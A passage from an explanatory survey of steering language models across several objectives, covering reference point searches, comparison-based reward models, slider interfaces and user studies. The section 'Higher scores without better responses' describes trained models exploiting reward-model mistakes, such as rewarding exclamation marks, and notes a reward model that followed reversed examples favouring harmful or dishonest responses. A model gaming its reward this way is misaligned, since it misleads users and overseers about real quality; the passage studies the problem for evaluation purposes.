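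### Letting targets or comparisons set the weights

An assistant could keep the weight vector internal and ask the user for something easier. Suppose the software has measured a weight-conditioned model's average scores on a set of test prompts, with these invented results:

| Weight on humour | Helpfulness | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 78 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 78 |
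| 1 | 20 | 80 |

The user asks for a helpfulness of 74 and a humour of 50. At a humour weight of 0.25, helpfulness beats its target by 4 points and humour falls short by 18, so the software raises the weight. At 0.5, helpfulness falls short by 12 and humour beats its target by 12, so the software lowers it. At 0.375, helpfulness is 72 and humour is 48, each 2 points short, and the software stops. This weight minimises the larger of the two shortfalls, which is the aim of a reference point method. The search works as long as raising the humour weight always raises humour and lowers helpfulness. With three or more objectives, the software would have to search over several weights at once.

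The reference point here only chooses a setting for a model that is already trained. Building a similar formula into training is riskier. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) trained image models that take a weight vector and compared several ways to combine the objectives. A weighted sum of separate losses produced a real blend at the middle setting between photorealism and sketch, but a formula based on the largest weighted loss made the images jump from one style to the other. Golan and colleagues suspect that the maximum makes training discontinuous. Jiang and colleagues, however, successfully used a maximum-based formula with SURF on two standard test problems.

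Targets also need units that people understand, and few users could say whether they want a helpfulness of 74. A user could instead point to an earlier response and ask for something funnier that is just as helpful. The reward model would score the earlier response for helpfulness, and that score would become a lower limit, as in a classification method.

Users can compare responses without using scores. Suppose the assistant shows responses made with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on humour, and the user likes the middle one best. If the user's value is linear in the two scores and the responses match the averages in the table, the right weight is between 0.35 and 0.65, and the next round can use weights within that range. Because a model's responses vary by chance, the assistant should show several from each setting. With only one, a funny answer from the serious setting could lead the assistant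 to try the wrong weights next.

Hong and colleagues built a reward model that takes comparisons directly. It reads example pairs with the better response marked, then judges new pairs by the same standard. For each response it produces a utility u and a number for the strength of the evidence. These define a Beta distribution over the probability that a is preferred to b. Its average is

μ = 1 / (1 + exp(u_b − u_a))

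and the evidence determines how narrow it is.

The researchers mixed examples in which the better response answered a harmless question with examples in which it refused a dangerous request. As the share of harmless questions rose, the reward model became better at recognizing when to answer and worse at recognizing when to refuse. In another test, they reversed the labels on between 0 and 100 percent of the examples. The share of reversed judgments differed from the share of reversed labels by an average of 7.6 percentage points with 64 examples and 9.9 points with eight.

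Two things limit its use for steering a chatbot. It changes only the reward model, so the assistant still has to generate several responses and pick the best, or train on the new scores. It also needs many examples to match an ordinary fixed reward model, which reached 70.2 percent accuracy on a general benchmark without any. Its own accuracy on that benchmark rose from 60.5 percent with one example to 67.6 with eight and 70.8 with 64. Users with unusual tastes have more to gain from it, because a fixed model can't adapt to them.

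This flexibility is also a safety problem, because the reward model followed reversed examples in up to 89 percent of cases, even when they favoured harmful or dishonest responses. A developer who lets users steer by example would need to set a minimum level of harmlessness that examples cannot change.

### Higher scores without better responses

The scores shown on any approximate frontier may be wrong. Reward models add a particular danger because training searches for responses that score well, and so tends to find the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a humour model gives ten extra points to any text full of exclamation marks. Training could then move the outcome (62, 62) to (62, 72) without making any response funnier. The user would see the frontier move outward, as if humour had increased with no loss in the other score.

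Luo and colleagues report that models trained for the tradeoff between helpfulness and humour were more prone to exploit the reward models in this way, without giving meaningful responses, so these models' smooth frontiers may look better than they are. MATO's frontier is less exposed to this problem because MATO never trains on the reward models used to measure the frontier.

Lee and colleagues took the responses that each method had produced for harmlessness and helpfulness and rescored them with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the frontier of Rewards-in-Context collapsed. Failing this check is strong evidence that a frontier is false, but passing it is weaker evidence that the frontier is real, since two reward models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes.

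MOC's large lead in hypervolume was also measured with reward models, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Golan and colleagues evaluated their image model with measures not used in training. Its hypervolume was 0.024, compared with 0.010 for soups and 0.011 for rewritten prompts.

Hong and colleagues try to reduce the problem within the reward model by adding a penalty that keeps it from becoming completely certain about its training pairs. With one example and their preferred setting, the highest probability it can give the preferred response is 11/12, or about 92 percent. This curbs overconfidence, but the model could still learn to treat exclamation marks as funny.

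Like other errors in a frontier, a false score can mislead an assistant about the user. If someone turns down the response scored as funnier because it isn't funny, an assistant relying only on the scores may infer that they don't care about humour. Checking the choice with a second reward model could catch the mistake.

Even accurate scores may not conflict enough to justify a slider. In the summarization task that Lee and colleagues used, the reward models for quality and factual accuracy scored responses almost independently. Many weight settings did worse on both objectives than some other setting, so a user moving the slider could make the summary worse on both.

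### People at the controls

Zhang and colleagues gave 12 people a writing tool that turns phrases in a prompt into sliders, switches and menus. A slider changes the effect of a phrase such as "funny" on each next token:

log p_λ = log p(without the phrase) + λ [log p(with the phrase) − log p(without the phrase)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, at 1 it works as in a normal prompt, and the slider goes up to 3. In the technical test described above, moving one point up the scale raised the perceived intensity by 0.61 points, almost twice the increase from using numbers in a prompt.

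Participants had 15 minutes to reproduce three versions of an email or an explanation, using either the tool or ordinary prompts. Each result earned up to four points for matching the target's tone, length and other features. The average was 3.61 with the tool and 3.31 with prompts, a small but statistically significant difference. Because the researchers set the goal, they could measure accuracy, which few experiments with people on interactive methods have done. The experiment can't show whether sliders help people find out what they want. Participants rated the tool 6.00 out of 7 for discovering new preferences, against 3.08 for prompts, but the tool could also suggest preferences to add, so the sliders may not explain the higher rating.

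*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) goes further by having software find the objectives. The software samples several responses to a prompt, finds the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most, and makes labelled sliders from up to three of them. In a study with 16 people, the sliders reduced mental demand, effort and frustration compared with prompting, while participants felt about equally successful with both. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, which is good evidence that people can recognize a useful direction they would not have named. However, each slider adjustment took about 15 seconds on average, while designers of navigation methods aim for a couple of seconds.

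Neither tool calculates a frontier. Their sliders change qualities separately, and the screen doesn't show how much accuracy or helpfulness the user gives up for a funnier text. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) likewise gave 16 people, mostly from research and technical backgrounds, a slider that controlled only the complexity of a chatbot's language. Researchers could test whether people can choose a tradeoff this way by putting a slider on a weight-conditioned model and repeating Buchanan and Corner's test of whether the starting point affects where people stop. They should hide the scores so that participants judge the responses themselves.
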